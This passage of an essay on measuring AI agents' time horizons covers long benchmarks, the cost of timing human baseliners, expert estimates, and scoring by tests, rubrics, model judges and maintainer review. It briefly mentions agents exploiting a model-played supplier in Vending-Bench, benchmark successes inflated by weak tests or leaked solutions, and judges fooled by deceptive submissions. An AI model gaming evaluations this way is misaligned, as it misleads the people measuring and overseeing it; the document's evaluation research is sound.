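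The design's great strength is that its tasks can keep getting larger. Software ranges from ten-line utilities to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, so developers could find targets that represent years of work. Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but agents were solving many of its early tasks before he finished it. Long runs are also a constraint, because one attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch's current leaderboard limits each attempt to seven days.

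### Open problems in mathematics

If nobody knows the answer to a task, the answer can't have leaked. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems on a website he runs, picking those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

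The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, which ends after 72 hours of work or $300 of spending. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The other four models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

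| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Agent's working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74: colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
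| 548: trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571: how many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The extra attempts helped on only a few problems and raised total spending from about $20,000 for the official run to more than $220,000. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

None of this shows how long these problems would take a person. Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931 and it stayed open for 95 years, but nobody knows how many hours mathematicians spent on it. Some long-standing problems turn out to need only a small change to known methods. Once someone publishes a proof, timing a person on the problem means little because they may have read it. METR's measure also leaves out rare expertise, whereas an unsolved conjecture is hard mostly because it needs an idea that no expert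 has had. Solving one shows that an agent can do something new, but the result can't be converted into hours of human work.

The secrecy doesn't last either. By late October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. No model that Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff late enough to include those solutions, but future models will. Comparisons that include those future models will have to use the 51 or fewer problems still unsolved, so within three months the benchmark lost a quarter of its problems for long-term use.

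### Simulated businesses and networks

Simulations can include much of what METR's tasks leave out. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. The simulation stops early if the cash runs out. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients through 34 software tools. It can't see what customers are willing to pay or how satisfied they are, so it has to infer both from sales records and simulated social media. Competitors improve, the economy shifts, and a bad decision may show up only weeks later as cancelled subscriptions.

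Money is scarce in this world, mistakes can be fatal and conditions keep changing, which are three of the five differences that Kwa and colleagues listed. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting balance in their best run out of three, and other agents often went bankrupt. A program that follows fixed rules made more money than any agent.

But CEO-Bench is long in steps and simulated time, which don't determine how long it would take a person. The 500 days are about 71 weeks, and the agent can take as many actions as it likes in each. A person who spent half an hour on each simulated week would need about 36 hours, and one who spent two hours would need about 143. The human time depends on how carefully the person plays, and no particular cash balance naturally counts as success. To turn the result into a time horizon, researchers would have to time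 people on the task and use their results to set a pass mark.

Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gives the agent a vending-machine business to run and has the same problem with human time. Chen and colleagues criticise it for offering a narrow set of decisions in a largely stable world. They also object that a language model plays the supplier, so an agent can gain from promises that no real supplier would believe. CEO-Bench closes that loophole by using explicit rules to produce nearly all the outcomes, but its simulated market contains only what its designers thought to include.

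The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. An agent has to break in and then complete a series of further steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. The work is hard to split because each step depends on the one before. The institute records how far the agent gets as well as whether it finishes.

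Such milestones matter more as the chain gets longer. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 30 stages and stops at its first failure. It finishes the whole chain only 21% of the time, although it gets through about 15 stages on average. A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish that agent from one that usually fails at stage two but occasionally finishes the chain. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, observed that researchers throughout the field are moving from single verdicts to scores for individual steps. The survey defines the length of a task by the number of decisions or actions it requires. That definition suits cyber ranges well, but 30 stages may take a skilled attacker a day or a month, so a developer who wants a time horizon still has to estimate the human time.

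### What it costs to build and check them

Few organisations publish what their tasks cost, and most of the public figures are for short tasks. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, flying buttress, estimated from job advertisements that the original FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions with known answers, cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate is little better than a guess. It assumed about 1,000 questions, or $400 to $2,000 each. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant for later work on the same benchmark, including a tournament to measure how well people do on it.

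Problems without known answers need more labour per task. For another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians write a separate checking program for each of 50 unsolved problems. Epoch AI says that paying them is the benchmark's main cost. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, said in the podcast that he reviews every problem himself and that the hardest part is finding suitable ones. They must be interesting and unsolved, and a computer must be able to verify their solutions. He has not been impressed by AI's suggestions.

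Even then the checks can fail. In July 2026, Epoch withdrew two of the problems because their checking programs might not have recognised correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the set has no solution of the required kind. A time horizon measured on such a suite would be badly distorted, because an agent's failure on an impossible task looks the same as failure on a hard one.

FrontierMath Erdős took less work to assemble because contributors to an open-source library maintained by Google DeepMind had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. Lean's proof checker verifies every solution without custom code.

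MirrorCode's specifications and many of its tests came from existing programs, but building it still took months of engineering. Adamczewski was the only person with much engineering experience who worked on it throughout, and he thought three full-time engineers would have been a lot faster. Different people can prepare target programs at the same time, but some groundwork has to come first. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that AI tools had doubled his speed, though he noted that people are poor judges of this.

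Agents keep improving while a suite is being built, so Burnham advises trying one of the hardest planned tasks on a current agent before building the rest, and publishing in small batches. He also argues that a benchmark is still useful if agents solve it on release, because it replaces a vague impression of their ability with a number. That is a good reason to build one, but a solved suite gives only a lower limit on the horizon, and METR already had a lower limit.

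### The tasks that are missing

The easiest of these designs to build take both the specification and the scorer from something that already exists, such as a program or a formal conjecture. Projects that have neither rarely become benchmark tasks. This selection could make agents look more capable than they are, because agents do best with exact goals and constant feedback.

The lower scores on messier tasks in the 2025 paper are some evidence of this. Kwa and colleagues had rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including novelty, limited resources and changing environments. They also tested three models on the changes to METR's own code that they had timed people making, and maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. On four of the six tasks, all three models scored zero or close to it. The agents did worse than the maintainers' own times would predict, but about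 as well as outside contractors' times would predict. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but this is one of the few tests that did not select tasks a program could score.

Adamczewski and Burnham disagree about how much this matters. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would score 50% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, he would have expected far larger effects on the economy than followed. He suspects that long, real-world work is inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark. Burnham replied that people expect too much, since a good score supports claims only about tasks like the ones tested. He is right about what the evidence supports, but Adamczewski's worry is relevant because forecasters use time horizons to make broader claims about when AI will do the work of researchers and engineers.

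The bias can also work against agents. An agent may find a correct proof of an Erdős conjecture but fail to express it in Lean, so Adamczewski and Bloom think their benchmark's scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. But neither their benchmark nor CEO-Bench measures how long its tasks take people, so neither can offset an upward bias in the horizon.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the level, because Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks. But they only compared tasks of up to about a day, and the gap between clean and real work probably widens as tasks get longer. Many things people do in an hour resemble a tidy one-hour task, whereas very few real projects resemble a month of working alone to an exact specification with a scorer always available.

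If so, longer suites could also distort the trend. Suppose hour-long test tasks are as hard for agents as real hour-long tasks, but month-long test tasks are only as hard as real projects a quarter of their length. An agent with a measured horizon of one work month would then have a horizon of about one work week on real projects. The measured horizon would be two doublings too high, or about seven months ahead at the recent pace, and it would grow faster than the horizon on real work.

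## Timing people on long tasks, and what it costs

METR can use an agent's result on a month-long task only if it knows that the task takes a person a month. It can time a one-hour task by paying a few people for an afternoon, but timing a month-long task the same way means paying each of them for about a month, during which developers keep releasing new models.

### How METR times people

Most of METR's human times come from HCAST, whose developers recruited people mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin, reports that 140 people made 563 attempts and earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Kwa and colleagues used about 460 attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, or between four and five per task, and 286 of these succeeded.

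Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agents and try to reach a target score. Software records their screens and audio so staff can check for cheating, and METR discards attempts with problems such as forbidden use of AI tools.

Two bonuses reward success and speed. Everyone who succeeds gets half their hourly rate multiplied by the average number of hours that baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person also gets their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Suppose a task takes eight hours on average and a baseliner earns $100 an hour. If they succeed in eight hours, they earn $800 in wages and a $400 bonus, or $150 an hour. If they succeed in six hours and are the fastest, they earn $600 in wages and $1,200 in bonuses, or $300 an hour.

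METR prefers the geometric mean of people's times on successful attempts because it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary average. Human times are roughly log-normal, so about as many people take more than twice the typical time as take less than half of it.

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the total time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for agents. Reading time matters little on long tasks. But people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they already knew, such as how to forward a network port, and they probably do this on long tasks too.

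HCAST measures how long people take to reach a fixed result. RE-Bench instead gave baseliners eight hours to score as high as they could, and used their average score as the pass mark.

TH1 uses about 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours of work, including the short tasks that METR's own employees timed. That is about 15 work months, or as much labour as 15 attempts at month-long tasks. The longest attempts in these early efforts were in PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. People's attempts there lasted 48 hours, a little over a work week.

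### A budget for longer tasks

Suppose METR wanted ten tasks of a given length, with three successful baselines for each. Suppose also that it paid $150 an hour, as the eight-hour baseliner above earned, and that 60% of attempts succeeded, which is close to the rate on HCAST. Three successes would take five attempts on average, so ten tasks would take 50 attempts:

cost = 50 × human time in hours × $150 = $7,500 × human time in hours

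| Human time of each task | Hours of paid work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 400 | $60,000 |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 2,000 | $300,000 |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 8,350 | $1.25 million |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 100,000 | $15 million |

The table assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. If people who fail stop halfway through on average, the total falls by a fifth. But Kwa and colleagues report that on longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If only 30% succeed, the total doubles, and ten month-long tasks cost $2.5 million.

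Ten tasks are also too few for a precise estimate, since even the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 were not enough. Timing 31 month-long tasks on the same assumptions would cost $3.9 million. Measuring a one-month horizon also requires some tasks that take about two work months, and each of those costs twice as much to time.

For a fixed number of tasks, the cost of timing people doubles when the tasks become twice as long. If task length has to keep up with agents whose horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that cost rises about tenfold a year. At the original pace of seven months per doubling, it more than triples each year.

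Collecting fewer baselines per task saves labour and reduces precision less than one might expect. The spread between people's times is roughly a factor of 2.3, so a single person's time is typically too high or too low by about that factor. If people's errors are independent, the geometric mean of three times is off by a factor of about 1.6. But a horizon estimate uses many tasks, and errors on different tasks partly cancel. Thirty tasks with one successful baseline each would take the same labour as ten tasks with three, and would probably give a better estimate, because tasks of the same length also differ in how hard they are for agents.

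The disadvantage is that someone has to build 20 more tasks, and METR would learn less about each one. If a single baseliner takes six weeks, nobody can tell whether the task is long or the person was slow.

METR probably can't pay such bills easily. It has about 30 people and relies mainly on private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* If each of them works 2,000 hours a year, the entire staff works 60,000 hours, which is less than it would take to time people on ten year-long tasks. AI companies could afford the timing, since even $15 million is tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to the same article, have gone into data centres and chips.

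Recruiting people may be harder than funding their work. People can fit an eight-hour task around a job, but not a month-long one. The 50 attempts budgeted above would require people with years of professional experience who are free for a month, and those who accept may not resemble the professionals METR wants to compare agents with.

### How long the timing takes

METR can't shorten a month-long attempt by splitting it between two people, because the one who takes over would have to learn what the other had done.

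Separate attempts can run at the same time, but some will fail, perhaps near the end. If three people start each task and each has a 60% chance of success, all three succeed on only 22% of tasks. The other tasks need a second round, which takes another month. Starting eight people on every task gives a 95% chance of at least three successes, but raises the cost of the month-long suite from $1.25 million to about $2 million.

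Models improve noticeably in that time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the longest horizon grows by almost half in two months. Cotra points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon more than twice as long. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR added seven new models to its chart and listed three more that it had not measured.

The problem is much worse for year-long tasks. At the recent pace, the best horizon would grow about ninefold during the 50 weeks people spent working on them. For the human times to be ready when agents reached a one-year horizon, the baseliners would have to start when the horizon was a little over a work month. Someone would have to pay $15 million for tasks that agents could almost never do at that point, based on a forecast that the suite is meant to test.

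Once METR has timed people on its tasks, it can at least reuse those times for every later model until agents solve nearly the whole suite.

### What the agents cost

Agent runs, by contrast, are a new expense for every model. If a run on a month-long task costs $10,000, ten tasks at METR's usual six runs each would cost $600,000 per model. The third model would bring the total to $1.8 million, more than the $1.25 million for the human times. Seven models, as many as METR added in those three months, would cost $4.2 million.

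The $10,000 figure is an illustration and is probably too high for existing tasks. The successful gotree run in MirrorCode cost $251, and the 19-day attempt at a larger program cost $2,600. At those prices, 60 runs would cost about $15,000 and $156,000, respectively. The Indian Express reports that the major AI companies also give METR free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. These credits cover much of the computing, so METR needs cash mainly to pay people.

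Long runs take time as well as money. METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks, and if single runs last 19 days, an evaluation could easily take a month or more. Repeated runs at a task mostly end the same way, so METR could do two runs per task instead of six, which would cost a third as much and lose little information.

Setting an agent's token budget is a more awkward problem. METR limits each run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A generous limit costs little on hour-long tasks, but on month-long tasks a limit may stop agents that would have succeeded with a larger budget. The measured horizon then depends partly on what the evaluator could afford.

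The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the cost of running agents is rising along with their horizons. If cost rises in proportion to the horizon, an agent's cost stays the same fraction of what the person it replaces would cost. If cost rises faster, agents could eventually have horizons of a month on tasks that would be cheaper to give to a person.

MirrorCode is some evidence against this. Epoch believes gotree would take an engineer two to 17 weeks, which would cost between $12,000 and $102,000 at $150 an hour. The agent cost $251, about 2% of the human cost at most. At a 50% success rate, a buyer needs two attempts per success on average, which only doubles the agent's cost.

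The attempts on Erdős problems look much less cheap. Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 to get five solutions, or about $44,000 each, and most of the money went on failed attempts. Nobody knows what a person's solution would cost. Ord's worry therefore seems premature for well-specified software, where long runs are still far cheaper than people. It is more serious for problems at the edge of what agents can do, because most of the spending there produces no solution.

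### Estimates in place of timings

Expert estimates cost almost nothing, and METR already depends on them for long tasks. In TH1, Kwa and colleagues used estimates for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks. In TH1.1, 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have estimated human times. The longer tasks added in TH2 also have estimated times, according to Newsroom America.

Staff based the estimates in TH1 partly on how long people had taken to finish similar tasks, and partly on informal test runs that didn't follow the rules for baselines. They needed estimates mostly for tasks that no baseliner had completed, so the hardest tasks tend to have the least reliable times.

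Such estimates can put tasks in the wrong order. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes METR's data for listing the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten. An agent that solves the easy version and fails the hard one then appears to pass a long task and fail a shorter one. Mistakes like this flatten the fitted curve, which tends to lengthen a strong agent's estimated 50% horizon.

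When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite to TH1.1, it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks and revised the human time for 26 of them, about one in six. For half of those 26, it also changed the definition of the task.

A uniform error in the estimates would not change the doubling time, but an error that varies with task length would. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of fixes to open-source programs. Annotators had guessed how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

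Compared with the times METR's contractors took, the annotators' guesses were too low mainly for the easiest tasks. Weaker models solve few of the harder tasks, so their horizons came out too short, which made later progress look steeper than it was. Kwa and colleagues think this may explain the gap. If so, guessed times made progress look about twice as fast as it was.

METR has pointed to similar trends in other domains as support for its own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses measured human times for some benchmarks and approximate annotations for others. In a reply to readers of his Transformer essay, Witkin objected that errors of this kind are correlated, because many of the benchmarks have guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and AI developers train their models heavily for all of them. He is right that benchmarks with the same flaw are not independent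 confirmations. But the SWE-bench result suggests that guessed times can also make trends disagree, so the broad agreement between domains is still some evidence for METR's trend.

A suite of month-long tasks will probably need expert estimates of how long people take on most of them. METR could time people on a few tasks at each length to measure how far off the estimates are. Even five timed tasks would show whether the estimates get worse as tasks get longer, which is the error that matters most for a forecast.

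### People who fail or leave

METR's human completion times leave out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people try a task, five succeed after eight hours, and five give up after eight hours. METR would record eight hours, but an employer would have paid for 16 hours per success. An agent that succeeds half the time would look mediocre even though it does as well as the people.

Kwa and colleagues defend leaving out failed attempts partly on practical grounds, since measuring how human success rises with time on every task would take far more baselines. They also think that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise. Because the bonuses depended on success, baseliners could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to an easier task. But Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures probably makes their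 times for long tasks too low. In its 2025 work on other domains, METR adjusted task lengths upwards where it had data on how often people failed.

Fitting the same curve to the baseliners' own results shows the size of the problem. METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so their 50% horizon should be about eight hours, but it came out at about an hour and a half. Taken literally, that figure would mean that GPT-5, with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, had overtaken skilled professionals by August 2025. Kwa and colleagues regard the human figure as artificially low.

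*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the success rate that people actually achieved at each task length, instead of requiring 50% at every length. This is sensible, because nobody should expect an agent to succeed half the time at tasks that skilled people complete a third of the time. On this basis, the post suggests that agents will match people's time horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. But the result depends on why the human baseliners failed. If many of them left to do better-paid tasks, the comparison overstates how well agents do relative to people.

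On month-long tasks, people have more opportunities to leave. If 10% of baseliners drop out each week, 64% are still working at the end of a work month, but almost nobody is left after a year. The $15 million budget requires at least 60% to remain after 50 weeks, so METR would have to keep dropouts to about 1% a week.

The people who stay are also likely to be those whose work is going well. Someone who realizes after two weeks that they need three months has a strong reason to quit, so the longest times tend to be missing from the data. The recorded human time would then be too short, and the error would probably grow with task length.

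RE-Bench's design avoids part of this. If everyone works for exactly a month and METR scores whatever they produce, a person who falls short of the target still contributes a result. Ten tasks with three people each would cost about $750,000 instead of $1.25 million, if nobody dropped out. But the pass mark would be the average of three people's scores, which one unusually good or bad month could change a lot. The design also needs a graded score that measures progress on unfinished work.

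### Who the baseliners are

Witkin objects mainly to the sample. Baseliners typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR's staff knew many of them directly or through others. He calculates that TH1 has only about three successful baselines per task, many by the same people. He thinks nobody can generalise from such a sample to all software engineers, and calls the attempt "unscientific in the extreme".

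The small number of people per task is the weaker part of this objection, because independent errors partly cancel over dozens of tasks. METR also wants the time of a skilled person who is new to the project, not of a typical software engineer. The shared background is a bigger problem, because adding tasks doesn't remove an error shared by everyone in the sample. People from strong universities whom METR's staff recommend are probably faster than most professionals. If so, METR's human times are too short for an ordinary engineer, and agents do better against that engineer than the chart suggests.

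Witkin also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in an experiment that measures how fast they work. The bonuses solve this problem only for the fastest baseliners. In the eight-hour example, someone with no chance of being fastest earns $1,200 for finishing in eight hours and about $1,400 for finishing in ten. This could make the human times too long, and it would matter more on a month-long task, where an extra week would pay $4,000. A fixed fee for finishing would remove the incentive to work slowly, but baseliners would then earn less per hour if a task took longer than expected, and more of them would probably quit.

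The slowdown from being new to a project may also change with the length of the task. It is large on short tasks. A maintainer of METR's code fixed a missing-file error in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. On another task, a maintainer needed 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 on a solution that still needed changes before it was usable.

A person who works on one project for a month learns most of what a maintainer knows. Being new to a project therefore probably adds a much smaller share of the total time on long tasks. If a contractor takes ten times as long as an insider on a one-hour task but only one and a half times as long on a month-long one, an agent whose horizon rises from an hour to a month on METR's scale has improved by a larger factor when measured in an insider's time.

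HCAST's rules forbade some AI tools, but baseliners on RE-Bench could use AI, and Kwa and colleagues say that this may have raised the human scores. Higher human scores raise the pass mark, which makes agents' horizons look shorter. A ban is hard to enforce on a month-long task because someone would have to check 167 hours of recordings for each attempt. Many skilled people may also not want to work for a month without tools they use every day.

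Letting people use AI tools would make the work easier to organise but would change the unit of measurement. Suppose AI doubles a programmer's speed, as Adamczewski guessed it did for his own work on MirrorCode. A task that takes an unaided person a work month then takes an aided person half a month, so the agent's horizon halves although the agent hasn't changed. As the tools improved, human times would keep shrinking, and the chart would understate the agents' progress. METR needs unaided times to compare models released years apart, even if fewer and fewer people work that way.

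### How much the errors change the result

The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026 gives an idea of how much this matters. METR's fit treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis replaces each time with a range that reflects how many people attempted the task, how many failed, and whether the time was a guess.

The doubling time hardly moved, and the confidence intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider, a small change since they were already very wide. But these intervals account only for errors that vary from task to task. If all the human times are off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction, an agent with a published horizon of 16 hours could have a true horizon of 7 or 37 hours.

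This has a fairly small effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date of a one-month horizon by only about five weeks, starting from a horizon of 16 hours. Both shifts are small compared with the disagreement about whether the trend will continue.

Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to one to two months of progress. Nearly all the corrections that Barry examined had the opposite effect, lowering the 50% horizon. If the best guess for Claude Opus 4.6 was about eight hours without the failures, counting them raises it to 10 to 12 hours, close to the 12 hours that METR published. This combination is rough because the two adjustments come from separate analyses, but it suggests that METR's errors partly cancel.

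The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would distort the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks recorded at 16 hours would have taken the people who did the short tasks 32 hours. An agent whose measured horizon grew from one hour to 16 (four doublings) would really have gone from one hour to 32 (five doublings), and the true doubling time would be 2.9 months instead of the measured 3.6. This bias is more likely in a suite of month-long tasks, because anyone paying $25,000 for a single attempt will want to give it to a person they trust to finish.

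## Scoring long, open-ended work

METR counts the time a person spends on a task only if they succeed, so somebody has to decide whether a month of paid work was a success. Each agent run also has to be scored as a pass or a failure, because METR fits its curve to those results.

A program can usually score a two-hour task automatically by comparing the output with the right answer, and it scores every agent the same way.

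A month-long project rarely has one right answer. If a company asks an engineer to build a system for handling refunds, several designs would be acceptable, and a grading program written for one may reject the others. Tests can confirm that customers get the right amount, but not that a colleague could understand and change the code. Some of the system's value also becomes clear only later, when tax rules change or sales triple and the system either still works or has to be rebuilt. Lee adds that people may disagree about whether a finished project went well, and that judging AI on such work is hard partly because judging human workers is hard too.

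Holistic scoring tries to capture these things by having a person or a model judge whether the whole result is good enough to use. Several methods fall between holistic scoring and a simple test, and those that check more cost more.

### Tests, milestones and rubrics

Automatic tests need an exact definition of correct behaviour, but they cost almost nothing to run once written. They can wrongly reject good work, but they seem to accept bad work more often. Chen and colleagues' survey of long-running agents cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked solutions.

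Scoring by milestones requires a list of intermediate goals that a program can check, which takes little more work than writing tests. Milestones could also help measure time horizons. If METR timed people up to each milestone, one month-long task would give results at several lengths, and an agent that got halfway would get partial credit. But milestones work only if every good solution passes through the same stages. This is true of attacking a network, where the attacker must get through the earlier machines to reach the last one, but not of building a refund system, which an engineer can start almost anywhere. An early design mistake may also surface only at the end, after the agent has received credit for stages that someone must now redo.

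Developers increasingly train agents on step-by-step signals, and evaluators increasingly grade them on similar ones. Chen and colleagues also warn that if both rely on the same mistaken idea of progress, scores will rise without the work getting better.

A rubric is a detailed list of requirements, each with a weight. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and each paper has a rubric written with one of its original authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 individual requirements, about 416 per paper, and an expert who knows the paper should be able to check each one in under 15 minutes. Each requirement is marked pass or fail. Related requirements form groups, and a group's score is the weighted average of its parts. For example, if a paper's main experiment has a weight of 3 and the agent earns 20% on it,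 while a side experiment has a weight of 1 and the agent earns 100%, the total is (3 × 20% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 40%.

Partial scores give information that a single pass-or-fail verdict would lose. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with or studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. If only a complete replication counted, both would have failed. The partial scores also show that o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and that people overtook it after about a day.

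An expert needs several full days to write a rubric, and the whole process, from first reading the paper to final approval, takes weeks. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write good rubrics. Grading one attempt by hand then takes tens of hours.

The score also depends heavily on what earns credit. On a version of PaperBench that graded only whether the agent had written the right code, o1 scored 43.4%. On the full benchmark, where the code also had to run and reproduce the paper's results, it scored 24.4% with the same scaffold. Turning either score into a time horizon would require a pass mark. The human score of 41.4% is a weak basis for one because it is the best of three attempts on only three papers.

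Rubrics also work only if someone already knows what a good result contains. Starace and colleagues could list hundreds of requirements because the research was already published. Nobody could write such a list for a month of original research before the work began.

### Model judges

Manual grading takes tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues had a language model grade the submissions. For each requirement, the model reads the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files, and returns a pass or a fail. Grading with OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66 per submission.

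PaperBench tested its judge on partial replications of five papers that humans had also graded. The judge agreed with the human grades 83% of the time, compared with 48% for random guessing. A judge based on o1 agreed 84% of the time but cost $830. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges are probably better.

With hundreds of requirements per paper, a judge's random mistakes largely cancel. They matter more if the judge gives a single verdict on a whole project. For example, the agent from earlier examples has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope *b* of 0.6. If the judge fails 17% of good results and passes 17% of bad ones, the agent's measured 50% horizon stays the same, because at that length the two kinds of error balance. But the task length at which its measured success is 80% falls from 3.2 hours to about half an hour.

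Errors in one direction are worse. Suppose the judge recognises all good work but also accepts a fifth of the failures. If *p* is the agent's true success rate, then

measured success = *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

This equals 50% when *p* is 37.5%, which the agent reaches on tasks of about 29 hours. A slightly lenient judge therefore nearly doubles the measured horizon. Judges are also likely to be more lenient on longer tasks, because a month's work gives them more places to overlook a fault. Starace and colleagues noted that researchers still needed to test judges against submissions designed to fool them.

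### When people review code that passed the tests

METR has compared automatic and holistic scoring twice on real software. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time.

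METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found that the project could not accept any of them as they stood. Four had passed all the tests, but those four lacked adequate tests of their own, most had poor documentation or formatting, and one didn't do the main job correctly. Staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

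Four submissions are too few to estimate reliably how often passing code is unusable. If maintainers would accept half of it, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. METR's staff also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) then ran a larger study with SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored each model relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scores 50%.

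Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than automatic scores. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The share that maintainers approved barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of the rejected changes failed only on code quality, so stricter scoring can hide progress.

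METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The study included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

The size of the changes may matter most for longer tasks. The original solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the SWE-bench study and more than 500 in the 2025 comparison, where reviewers rejected everything. This is weak evidence that more can go wrong that the tests don't check as the work gets larger, because the two studies also differ in their models, reviewers and standards. A month of programming usually involves far more than 500 lines.

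### How the scorer changes the horizon

The same agent can have very different time horizons depending on how its work is scored. METR applied its horizon method to the SWE-bench results and got about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under automatic scoring but about eight minutes under maintainer review. That gap is nearly three doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and similar in length. Part of the gap probably comes from inconsistent reviewing, since maintainers rejected about a third of the human solutions too.

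The fitted curve shows why the horizon is so sensitive. Suppose that reviewers accept a fixed share of the results that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. To reach 50% under review, the agent then has to pass the tests more than half the time, which it does only on shorter tasks. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon under automatic scoring and *b* of 0.6:

| Share of passing results that reviewers accept | Test success needed for 50% overall | 50% horizon under review |
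|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 16 hours |
| 90% | 56% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 63% | 9 hours |
| 60% | 83% | 2.5 hours |
| 50% | 100% | none |

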